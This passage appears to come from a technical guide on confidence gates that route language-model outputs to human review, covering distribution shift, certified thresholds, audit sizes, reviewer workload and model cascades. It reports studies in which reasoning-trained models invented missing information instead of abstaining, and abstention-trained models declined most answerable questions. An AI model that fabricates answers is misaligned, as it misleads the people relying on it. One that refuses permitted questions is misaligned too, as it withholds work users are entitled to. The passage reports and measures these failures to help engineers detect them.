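If the scores have risen but nothing else has changed, a higher threshold fully repairs the gate. The outputs are still in the same order, so accepting the top 780 again gives the old risk of 7.7%. If base accuracy has fallen, a stricter threshold can bring the risk back down, but only at a lower coverage than before. A worse ranking also lowers the coverage possible at the old risk, and if many of the most confident outputs are wrong, no threshold will bring the risk back down.

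A fall in base accuracy also changes what a calibrated score means. If the signal separates right from wrong as well as before, the odds that an output with a given score is correct shrink in proportion to the model's overall odds of being correct. When accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the overall odds fall from 0.80/0.20 = 4 to 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. The odds for an output with a calibrated score of 0.95 then fall from 19 to 1 to about 8.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.90. Chow's rule requires 0.95 at the refund prices, so the gate would accept refunds that a person should review.

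### What happens on unfamiliar data

Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on two kinds of shift. CIFAR-10C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression, to the CIFAR-10 photographs at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 is a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below the perfect-ordering bound, and the classifiers assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

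The widening gap doesn't quite prove that the ranking got worse, even though that bound already allows for the model's lower accuracy. As the comparison of two random signals showed, the gap also tends to widen when accuracy falls and the quality of the ranking stays the same.

Alves and Vermeersch applied the probe they had trained on SQuAD and TruthfulQA, unchanged, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including questions about biomedicine, school textbooks and film plots. The language model answered 65% of these correctly, compared with 81% of the original questions.

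| | Original datasets | Six new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 81% | 65% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers at a threshold of 0.5 | 95% | 88% |
| Share of correct answers accepted at that threshold | 76% | 63% |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy, threshold chosen again | 62.1% | 20.7% |

At the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%. Alves and Vermeersch say that their data do not separate the effect of lower base accuracy from that of changed scores, but the published figures allow a rough estimate at the fixed threshold. On the original data, the gate accepted 76% of correct answers and about 17% of wrong ones. If it had kept those rates while base accuracy fell to 65%, its accepted answers would have been about 89% accurate, close to the 88% observed. The fall in base accuracy therefore accounts for most of the rise in the error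 rate. The changed scores mainly reduced coverage, to about 47% instead of the 55% expected from the fall in base accuracy alone.

Choosing a new threshold restored the probe's accuracy to 95% but cut its coverage to 20.7%, a third of the old level. That figure is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold on the same answers they used to test it. No other signal covered more than 0.4% of answers at the 95% target. At a 90% target, the probe covered 39.1%, while the coverage of token log-probability fell from 71.8% to 1.5%. All six new datasets supplied a passage with each question, as SQuAD does, so a real change of task could be harder still.

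Some thresholds transfer to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports an experiment that set thresholds on *LongFact* and applied them to *FactScore*, both tests of factual accuracy in long answers. The trade-off between risk and coverage was worse on *FactScore*, but the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the strict ones. A team can't tell in advance whether its threshold will transfer, because that depends on how the new data affect both the model and the signal.

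### Guarantees outside their calibration data

One way to prepare for a shift is to fit the confidence signal partly on unfamiliar data. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Kamath, Jia and Liang did this for question answering in 2020. They trained a calibrator to predict errors, using examples from both the original domain and others.

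*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar idea with the certified thresholds described earlier. Its models choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. A small classifier uses the options' probabilities, the margin between the top two and the number of options to predict whether the choice is wrong. It was trained on ordinary tasks and on two datasets that stood in for unfamiliar tasks.

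They then tested several gates on nine shifted datasets, with new subjects, different proportions of each label or altered lists of options. With three training runs per model, each gate had 27 tests. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. The first figure in each cell is for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and the second for one with 4 billion.

| Gate | Coverage | Mean selective risk | Tests above 10%, of 27 |
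|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with a single option | 53.6% / 73.8% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| Certified threshold on the top probability | 43.4% / 55.5% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Certified threshold on the learned score | 37.9% / 55.8% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Learned score, stricter of two certified thresholds | 35.0% / 52.0% | 5.2% / 3.6% | 3 / 2 |

The conformal gate's guarantee never limited selective risk, and the certified limits of the other three gates hold only for data like their calibration data. On shifted data, the same certification procedure worked much better with the learned score than with the top probability. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the top probability means something different with four options than with 77, whereas the learned score accounts for the number of options.

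For the last gate, the researchers certified one threshold on ordinary data and another on the stand-in data, then applied the stricter one to every input. They noticed how well this rule worked only after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

A few of the violations would probably have occurred without any shift, because the certification allowed each threshold a 10% chance of failure and the risk measured on a small test set can exceed the limit by luck. The mean risks are also understated, because a gate that answers nothing on a dataset counts as having zero risk there. At a 5% target, the full SHIFT-JEV system had no violations on either model, but only because it answered almost nothing (0% and 1.4% of shifted inputs).

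On some of the datasets, no threshold could have worked. One of them, Banking77, tests whether a model can pick the purpose of a bank customer's message from a list of 77. The smaller model was right on only 18% of the messages. On Banking77 and a set of financial tweets, even its most confident 5% of choices were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

A gate can fail when the answer options change, even if the question is familiar. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers, SHIFT-JEV abstained on only 40% of items with the smaller model and 41% with the larger. An agent is in much the same situation when its tool list no longer contains the right tool.

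### When the mix of cases changes

Selective risk can rise when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model and gate perform as before on each kind of input. Suppose 90% of accepted outputs are routine cases with a 1% error rate, and 10% are difficult cases with an 11% error rate. The selective risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. If difficult cases grow to 40% of accepted outputs, the risk becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11%, or 5%.

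In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a single certified threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of topics and difficulty levels shifted. The paper proposes certifying a separate threshold for each of these groups, with a correction for the number of groups. On ARC-Challenge, two models then had no violations in 500 trials, but their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the method either abstained on everything or still let one group exceed the limit.

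The same problem matters more when the groups are people. Jones and colleagues observed in 2021 that abstention can widen disparities between groups, and Rabanser and Papernot repeat the warning. In this invented example, the model answers 1,000 questions from each of two groups, and its confidence signal can separate right from wrong answers for group A but not for group B.

| | Accuracy without gate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with gate |
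|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 97.6% |
| Group B | 80% | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 80.0% |
| Both | 85% | 1,370 of 1,700 | 160 of 300 | 89.5% |

The gate raises overall accuracy, but only group A benefits, and the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 10 points to nearly 18. Group B also waits for human review more often. If the model were more confident in its wrong answers for group B than in its right ones, the gate would lower that group's accuracy.

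The overall risk–coverage curve doesn't show this. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting results for each sensitive group and documenting what happens to the people whose cases the system defers. They also warn that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

### Importance weighting and its limits

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labelled data can still give the new selective risk. *Importance weighting*, one of the remedies on Rabanser and Papernot's list, counts each old example more or less heavily according to how common its kind has become:

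w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Here p_old(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of input x before and after the shift. The estimated selective risk is the total weight of the accepted examples the model gets wrong, divided by the total weight of all accepted examples.

Take 1,000 accepted calibration examples, with 9 errors in 900 routine cases and 11 errors in 100 difficult ones. When difficult cases grow from 10% to 40% of accepted outputs, each gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each routine case gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The estimate is

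(0.67 × 9 + 4 × 11) / (0.67 × 900 + 4 × 100) = 50/1,000 = 5%,

which is the correct new risk, found without labelling any new outputs.

Free text may have no obvious categories to count. An engineer can then train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being new, that input's weight is q/(1 − q).

Weighting makes the labelled data less informative. The effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight. Here, the 1,000 labelled examples count as only 500. If difficult cases had made up only 1% of the old data, each would need a weight of 40. The 1,000 examples would then count as about 61, and the estimate would depend heavily on ten difficult cases.

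Reweighting the old data cannot make up for a new kind of input that they don't contain. A classifier can also produce extreme weights if it relies on an irrelevant difference between the old and new data, such as the date in each message.

Importance weighting fails more seriously when the error rate for a given kind of input changes. Suppose a supplier renames its products and the error rate on difficult cases rises from 11% to 20%. The true selective risk is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%, but the weighted estimate is still 5% because it uses the old labels. Importance weighting is therefore unsuitable after the model changes, because the old labels were assigned to outputs that the new model may never produce.

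### A new model is also a shift

Updating a model can change which inputs it gets wrong and how confident it is in them, even if the update raises accuracy.

Training a model to reason step by step is one example. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no definite answer or lack necessary information. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight.

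Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The reasoning models often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

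Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, reduced abstention. They used a language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences are unreliable.

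The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer evidence shows the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their ordinary versions and again attributed the weaker abstention to reasoning training. The models reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved their abstention, so training a model to reason doesn't have to weaken its abstention.

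The evidence is mixed on whether larger models abstain better. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size had almost no effect from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to abstain better. Neither result shows how the newest frontier models behave, so a team has to test the model it is about to install.

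All of these studies measured whether the model itself declined to answer. An external gate can still stop an answer the model should not have given, but only if the gate's signal ranks such answers low. There is less direct evidence on how reinforcement learning affects that signal, beyond Damani and colleagues' observation that rewards based only on correctness often make calibration worse.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it should answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved documents. Abstention training raised correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3% for a model with 3 billion parameters. But the trained model attempted only 43.6% of answerable questions, and the share of answerable questions it answered correctly fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A team that installed it behind an existing gate would see fewer silent failures and might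 not notice that the model was declining most answerable questions.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an update has broken the gate. Saeed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shihab and colleagues in which repeated fine-tuning broke conformal guarantees before it lowered accuracy. A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean the gate works better, either. Zhang and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of abstention training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

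### How many accepted outputs to audit

The only direct way to measure selective risk in deployment is to have someone check a random sample of the accepted outputs that nobody would otherwise review. Customer complaints are no substitute, because a customer who receives a convincing wrong answer has no reason to complain.

Suppose a gate had a selective risk of 2% when the team installed it, and the team wants to notice if this rises to 5%. It checks n accepted outputs and raises an alarm if at least k are wrong. The chance of an alarm at a true error rate r is

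P(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) · rʲ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

With r = 0.02 this gives the chance of a false alarm, and with r = 0.05 the chance of detecting the rise.

| Outputs checked | Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarm at 2% | Detection at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 2% | 24% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 56% |
| 200 | 8 | 5% | 79% |
| 300 | 11 | 4% | 89% |

An audit of 50 outputs will usually miss the rise. About 200 are enough to detect it four times out of five, and about 300 nine times out of ten. These figures apply to one gate and one group, so a team that wants a four-in-five chance of detection in each of four customer groups needs about 200 outputs from each.

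The sampling rate determines how many errors the system accepts before the alarm. If reviewers check 5% of accepted outputs, the system has accepted 4,000 by the time they have checked 200. At a 5% error rate, those 4,000 outputs contain about 200 errors, 120 more than at the old rate. A higher sampling rate finds the problem sooner but takes more of the reviewers' time.

Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of one, a team should expect two or three a year. The team can tighten the gate at the first alarm, then check a second sample of 200 before starting a laborious recalibration.

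The risk can rise above 2% without triggering an alarm. An audit with 7 errors in 200 stays below the alarm level, but it is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6.5%, by the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence.

Labels for the stopped outputs often require no extra work, because people are already reviewing those cases. The team can combine these labels with the audited sample to estimate all four cells of the 1,000-case table. It has to allow for the different sampling rates, since it checks every stopped output but only a few of the accepted ones. It can then calculate base accuracy and AUROC on current data and see which of the three failures has occurred. Alves and Vermeersch also suggest using audited high-confidence answers to retrain the confidence signal.

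### Warnings that need no labels

The acceptance rate is available immediately and takes no extra work to monitor. It should be stable if the inputs haven't changed. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds for various abstention rates on one half of the data and tested them on the other half. In every setting, the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. With an acceptance rate of 78% and 1,000 independent inputs a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a day with a 69% acceptance rate would be a clear warning.

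A steady acceptance rate is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. In the table of three failures, coverage fell when base accuracy fell and rose when the scores rose. But it stayed at 78% when the ranking worsened, even though the risk reached 12.8%.

Saeed and colleagues tested several other warning methods on simulated input streams. One was a *CUSUM* detector, which adds up deviations from a signal's usual level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Another measured how far each input lay from familiar ones. Combined, they detected a complete change of subject in 97% or 98% of streams, usually after about a dozen inputs.

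These detectors almost never noticed a change in how often each label was correct, because each separate input still looked familiar. For this, Saeed and colleagues compared the labels the model had recently chosen with their usual frequencies. If a system normally sends 30 of every 50 tickets to billing and 20 to repairs, but now sends 15 and 35, then

χ² = (15 − 30)²/30 + (35 − 20)²/20 = 18.75,

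which is far more than chance would normally produce. This test detected 95% of such shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%.

This kind of alarm means the inputs have changed, possibly harmlessly. The shifts in label frequency did not lower accuracy in this experiment. Distance from familiar inputs was also nearly useless for predicting individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger. An alarm should therefore trigger an audit, because checking whether the gate is letting more errors through requires labels.

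### Recalibrating and falling back

The team knows in advance about a change of model, prompt or tool, so it can recalibrate before the change goes live. It runs the new version on recent inputs without acting on the results, grades the new outputs, and refits the score if it uses a calibrated probability or a probe. It then chooses a threshold and checks the error limit on separate labelled data. In the experiments in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, recalibration restored the guarantee after a change of prompt.

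The new labelled set has to be large enough. After retraining their models, Saeed and colleagues certified new thresholds on 160 examples for each kind of data, again with a 10% error limit. The smaller model did well on CLINC150, a set of customer requests, where it answered 44.5% of inputs with a 4.5% error rate. But its error rate on the original tasks was 11.6%, and on the financial tweets it answered only about five of 400 and got two of those wrong.

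Until the new labels are ready, the gate can switch to a stricter threshold and accept fewer outputs. Saeed and colleagues simulated making this switch automatically after each alarm and counted how many streams still exceeded the 10% limit.

| Data after the shift | Smaller model, before → after switch | Larger model, before → after switch |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic questions | 98% → 44% | 100% → 84% |
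| News topics in very uneven proportions | 6% → 4% | 20% → 0% |
| Reworded options | 60% → 36% | 8% → 2% |
| CLINC150, customer requests | 20% → 38% | 0% → 0% |

The switch usually helped, but on MMLU many streams still exceeded the limit because the models assigned high confidence to wrong answers. On CLINC150 it made the smaller model's results worse, as coverage fell from 14% to 5% and the error rate among the remaining answers rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Lower coverage reduces selective risk only if the signal still ranks the new outputs correctly. If an audit shows that even the most confident outputs are often wrong, the gate should send every case to a person until the team has a signal that works on the new data.

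## Counting the cost in throughput

A gate takes computation and people's time, and it delays or loses some work that was correct. For an agent that makes N runs a day, the daily costs are:

| Cost | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Lost outputs | N · f · B | f: share of runs that would have ended correctly but that a stop ends for good; B: value of a correct run |
| Delay | N · s · (W + t) · d | s: stops per run; W: wait for a reviewer; t: length of a review; d: cost of a minute's delay |
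| Computation for the signal | N · q · c | q: extra inference, as a multiple of one run; c: inference cost of one run |
| Retries | N · (a − 1) · c | a: average number of attempts per run |
| Human review | N · s · t · w | w: cost of a reviewer's minute |

If nobody handles the stops, the main drawback of abstention is lost outputs. In the 20-step example, the share of runs that finished correctly fell from 67% to 24% when every stop ended the run, a loss of about 430 correct runs in every 1,000. Handling the stops saves those runs, but someone has to do the reviews.

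### Hours in the review queue

That agent averaged 1.26 stops per run when every stop was resolved. At 1,000 runs a day and four minutes a stop, review takes 84 hours a day, or 10.5 full-time reviewers. Only 22% of the stops are real errors (1.4 of every 6.3), so about 65 of those hours go to approving correct steps, and each error caught takes 18 minutes of review time. Halving the false-stop rate from 5% to 2.5% would cut the workload to 51 hours a day while reviewers still caught the same errors.

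A single gate at completion, by contrast, stops about 270 of the 1,000 runs, and 87% of those had gone wrong. In 84 hours, a reviewer could spend about 19 minutes on each stopped run.

Having enough hours on paper doesn't ensure a short wait, because stops arrive unevenly. Suppose they arrive at random, and review times vary at random around a mean of t. If one reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

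W = t · ρ/(1 − ρ).

The table gives this wait for four-minute reviews. The last column shows the wait when ten reviewers share one queue, calculated with the Erlang C formula, which extends the model to several reviewers.

| Share of time busy | Wait with one reviewer | Wait with ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 49 seconds |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
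| 95% | 76 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours | 39 minutes |

Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits, so a rule that only one employee may approve refunds can cause long delays even if the team as a whole has time to spare. But a large team can fall behind with little warning. Eleven reviewers could handle the 84 hours with an average wait of under seven minutes, yet about 5% more stops would be more than they could finish, and the backlog would grow all day.

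A shift in the data can easily cause such an increase. When base accuracy fell in the earlier example, coverage dropped from 78% to 69%, so stops rose by 41%. A team that had been busy 80% of the time would then need 113% of its hours. Any output still in the queue at the end of the day has to stay stopped, because approving it automatically after a timeout would make it a possible silent failure again.

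### Attention under load

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error the gate sends them. But a reviewer who approved every stop unread would be right 78% of the time, so reviewers have little reason to look closely. If they miss one real error in five, 84% of runs finish correctly instead of 89%. If they approve everything, 67% do, the same as with no gate, and the stops still cause delays.

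The most detailed recent measurements of review load come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) they merged. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

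| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled and accounted for almost all of the extra load.

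A silent approval isn't necessarily careless. The company saw no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet. The results also come from a single company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who have heavy review loads, also warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews.

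The time per review can change too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds at their company, but pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

This evidence concerns heavy load, a slightly different problem from frequent false alarms. A team can measure how false alarms affect its own reviewers by adding stops with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 20%, give or take about 11 points.

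When reviewers can't examine everything, lowering the threshold is better than letting them skim. A lower threshold releases the stopped outputs most likely to be correct, whereas a tired reviewer may approve any of them. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output.

### The price of a confidence signal

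Checking agreement between runs with three extra trajectories takes four times the inference of a single run. The judge that Bouchard and Chauhan used to compare outcomes adds three more calls, each with two full transcripts as input.

Asking the agent to assess its finished run takes only one call. If each of 20 steps adds the same amount of text and the model reads the whole history on every call, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units of text over the run. A final call adds about 20 units, or roughly a tenth more. The table uses the same count, with no discount for text the model has already read.

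| Signal | Extra inference, in runs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | Access to the probabilities |
| Probe on hidden states | Almost 0 | Graded examples for each new version of the model |
| Self-assessment of the finished run | About 0.1 | None |
| Agreement in actions over three reruns | 3 | A sandbox |
| Agreement in outcome over three reruns | About 3.6, less with a cheap judge | A sandbox and a judge model |

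The sandbox may cost more than the inference. It has to copy every record the agent might touch, as it was when the original run began. A customer-service agent also needs somebody to talk to. Bouchard and Chauhan used GPT-4.1-mini to play the customer in the τ²-bench tasks, but a company can't ask a real customer to repeat a conversation three times.

An expensive signal can pay for itself if it saves enough reviews. At the refund prices, where a review costs 10, reviews from the gate at completion cost about 2.7 per run. If the inference for a run costs 0.1, three reruns add 0.3 and break even if they remove 0.03 stops per run, about one in nine. If the inference costs 1, the reruns add 3, which is more than the entire review bill, so to break even they would also have to prevent silent failures. In Bouchard and Chauhan's averages, agreement in actions had an AUROC only 0.014 higher than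 self-assessment, which gives little reason to expect savings that large.

A probe reduces the cost of computation but adds the cost of labelling. Alves and Vermeersch trained one with 2,305 parameters that needs at most one additional pass through the model. If grading costs 10 per example, 1,000 labels cost 10,000. A company that makes 1,000 runs a day and replaces its model after 100 days would spread that over 100,000 runs, adding 0.1 to each. At 100 runs a day, the same labels would add 1 per run.

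### Retries and hard inputs

Suppose every stop triggers a new attempt, and each attempt passes the gate with probability φ, independently of the others. The average number of attempts is then 1/φ. For the gate from the 1,000-case table, φ is 0.78, so the average is 1.28. After three attempts, 0.22³ of the inputs, or about 1%, would still be stopped.

This estimate is too low because real inputs differ in difficulty. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and pass with 95% probability on each attempt, and the other 20% are hard and pass with 10% probability. The pass rate on the first attempt is still 78%, but retries pass much less often.

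| | All inputs alike | 80% easy, 20% hard |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt passes | 78% | 78% |
| Second attempt passes, after one stop | 78% | 25% |
| Still stopped after three attempts | 1% | 15% |
| Average attempts with no limit | 1.28 | 2.84 |

Of the inputs that stop on the first attempt, 82% are hard. A team that planned for 11 unresolved cases in every 1,000 would get 146. A limit of three attempts keeps computation low, at an average of 1.38 attempts per input, but reviewers still have to handle the extra cases.

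The pass rate on second attempts shows which case applies. If it is far below the rate on first attempts, a third attempt will mostly waste computation. Outputs that pass only after several attempts also need a separate audit, because hard inputs are overrepresented among them.

### A million steps without an error

Retrying worked extremely well in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. A model that gets each move right with 99.9% probability would have almost no chance of finishing without an error.

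Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for every vote on every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model, GPT-4.1-mini, returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER applies two checks at each step:

- It discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, then draws another.
- It keeps drawing responses until one answer has three more votes than any other.

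The first check is a form of abstention whose signal takes no extra work to obtain. Because each step is so small, a false stop wastes one short call instead of four minutes of a person's time.

If a response is correct with probability p, and all wrong responses give the same answer (the worst case), the probability that voting with a lead of k selects the correct move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

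With p = 0.999, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The expected number of calls for S steps is approximately

S · k / (v · (2p − 1)),

where v is the share of responses that pass the length and format checks. If nearly all of them do, this is about three calls per step, or a little over three million in total. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

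Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped more with steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the software accepted very long responses and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds removed some of these repeated errors. Repairing malformed output can therefore hide a useful sign that the answer may be wrong.

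The result depends on conditions that most agent tasks don't meet:

- The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The researchers knew in advance how to divide the task into minimal steps.
- MAKER could compare answers exactly, and drawing another vote had no side effects.
- The correct move was more likely than any wrong one at every step, and errors rarely repeated.

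Voting lowers accuracy when the correct answer is not the most likely one. If p is 0.4, a lead of three selects the correct answer only 23% of the time. One of the million steps took 18 rounds to produce a winner, for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues note that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and they suggest paraphrasing the prompt between votes to make errors less alike.

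Assigning more moves to each call also raises the cost steeply, because two long responses rarely match in every decision. At 99% accuracy per move, their formulas imply that the whole task would cost more than 100 times as much with 500 moves per call as with one.

### Sending stops to a stronger model

A *cascade* runs a cheap model first and sends its abstentions to a stronger one. If the two models cost c₁ and c₂ per input, and the first settles a share φ₁ of the inputs, the average cost is

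c₁ + (1 − φ₁) · c₂.

This is less than c₂ whenever φ₁ exceeds c₁/c₂. If the cheap model costs a twentieth as much as the strong one, the cascade saves money once the cheap model answers more than 5% of the inputs.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cascade of models to judge which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. It starts with Mistral-7B, a small open model, then tries GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. Each model answers the same question several times, each time simulating a different person from examples of their past preferences. The model's confidence is its average probability for the preferred text, which is low when the simulated people disagree. Fixed-sequence testing on labelled examples sets a confidence threshold for each model.

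On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the cascade judged 79.1% of the cases and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of the judgments. Of all cases, therefore, about 30% reached GPT-4, which settled 9% and abstained on the remaining 21%. The last model in a cascade receives mainly hard cases, so its usual coverage doesn't reliably predict how many it will settle.

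The thresholds mattered at least as much as the cascade. In a test on summaries, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with people and randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time into 500 calibration examples and a test set.

| Method | Coverage | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepts scores of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
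| GPT-4, threshold met the target on the calibration data | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, accepts scores of at least 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| Cascade, certified thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The certified cascade lost only two points of coverage compared with GPT-4 and an uncertified threshold, and it met the target nearly twice as often.

The savings are smaller than they appear, because the confidence signal used five prompts per model. On the summaries, the cascade sent about 68% of cases to GPT-4, for an average of 3.4 GPT-4 calls per case. That is fewer than the five calls needed to run GPT-4 with the same signal on every case, but more than the single call of a plain GPT-4 judge. These models are several generations old, so a team should measure φ₁ and the cost ratio again for its own pair.

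### Abandoning a line of reasoning midway

A gate can also save computation by stopping a model before it finishes a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit*, from April 2026, presents a method for models that reason step by step. After every token, a small network uses the model's hidden state to estimate V, the probability that the final answer will be correct. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, the model should stop as soon as V falls below r.

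The network has only about 10,000 parameters. To train it, the researchers generated complete answers, graded them, and labeled every position in an answer with that answer's grade. They tested two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on school maths problems from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench.

On OlympiadBench, the smaller model, Phi-3, answered 16% of problems correctly when it never abstained. When the method abandoned 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before the model began to write. For the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 69% for the best such method.

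Deciding before generation saves more tokens than abandoning answers midway, since the model writes nothing for the problems it skips. At a 10% abstention rate, abandoning midway saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding in advance, or about 6% to 9% of all tokens if the skipped answers would have been of average length. The savings become large only when the model abandons most problems, so at low abstention rates the better selection of answers matters more than the saved computation.

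On average, the method stopped in the first half of an answer, which seems to conflict with the weak halfway signals in Li and colleagues' research agents. But a wrong step in a maths solution often can't be undone, whereas the research agents often switched paths and recovered. This difference matters because the method stops for good the first time V falls below r, even if the answer would have recovered later, and the theory in *Knowing When to Quit* counts every such recovery as a loss. A team should check how often low-scoring runs recover before ending them early.

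### The threshold for a limited team

With unlimited review, Chow's rule put the refund threshold at 0.95, because an error costs 200 and a review costs 10. Suppose the 1,000 cases from the earlier table arrive in one day with these calibrated scores:

| Probability of being correct | Outputs | Expected errors | Expected error cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 280 | 28 | 20 |
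| 0.72 | 100 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 80 | 160 |

A threshold of 0.95 sends 600 outputs to review. Three reviewers who take four minutes per case can handle at most 360 in an eight-hour day, so the company needs a lower threshold.

Filling all 360 places would be a mistake, because the wait grows without limit as the reviewers approach full use. If n is the number of stops and K the daily capacity, treating the team as one reviewer who works three times as fast gives an average wait of

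W(n) = (n/K) · 480/(K − n) minutes.

Let E(n) be the expected number of errors among the outputs that nobody reviews, and let each minute of waiting cost 0.1. The total daily cost is

T(n) = 200 · E(n) + 10n + 0.1 · n · W(n).

Reviewing the least confident outputs first gives these totals:

| Reviews per day | Silent errors | Average wait | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 60 | 2 minutes | 14,246 |
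| 320 | 32 | 11 minutes | 9,941 |
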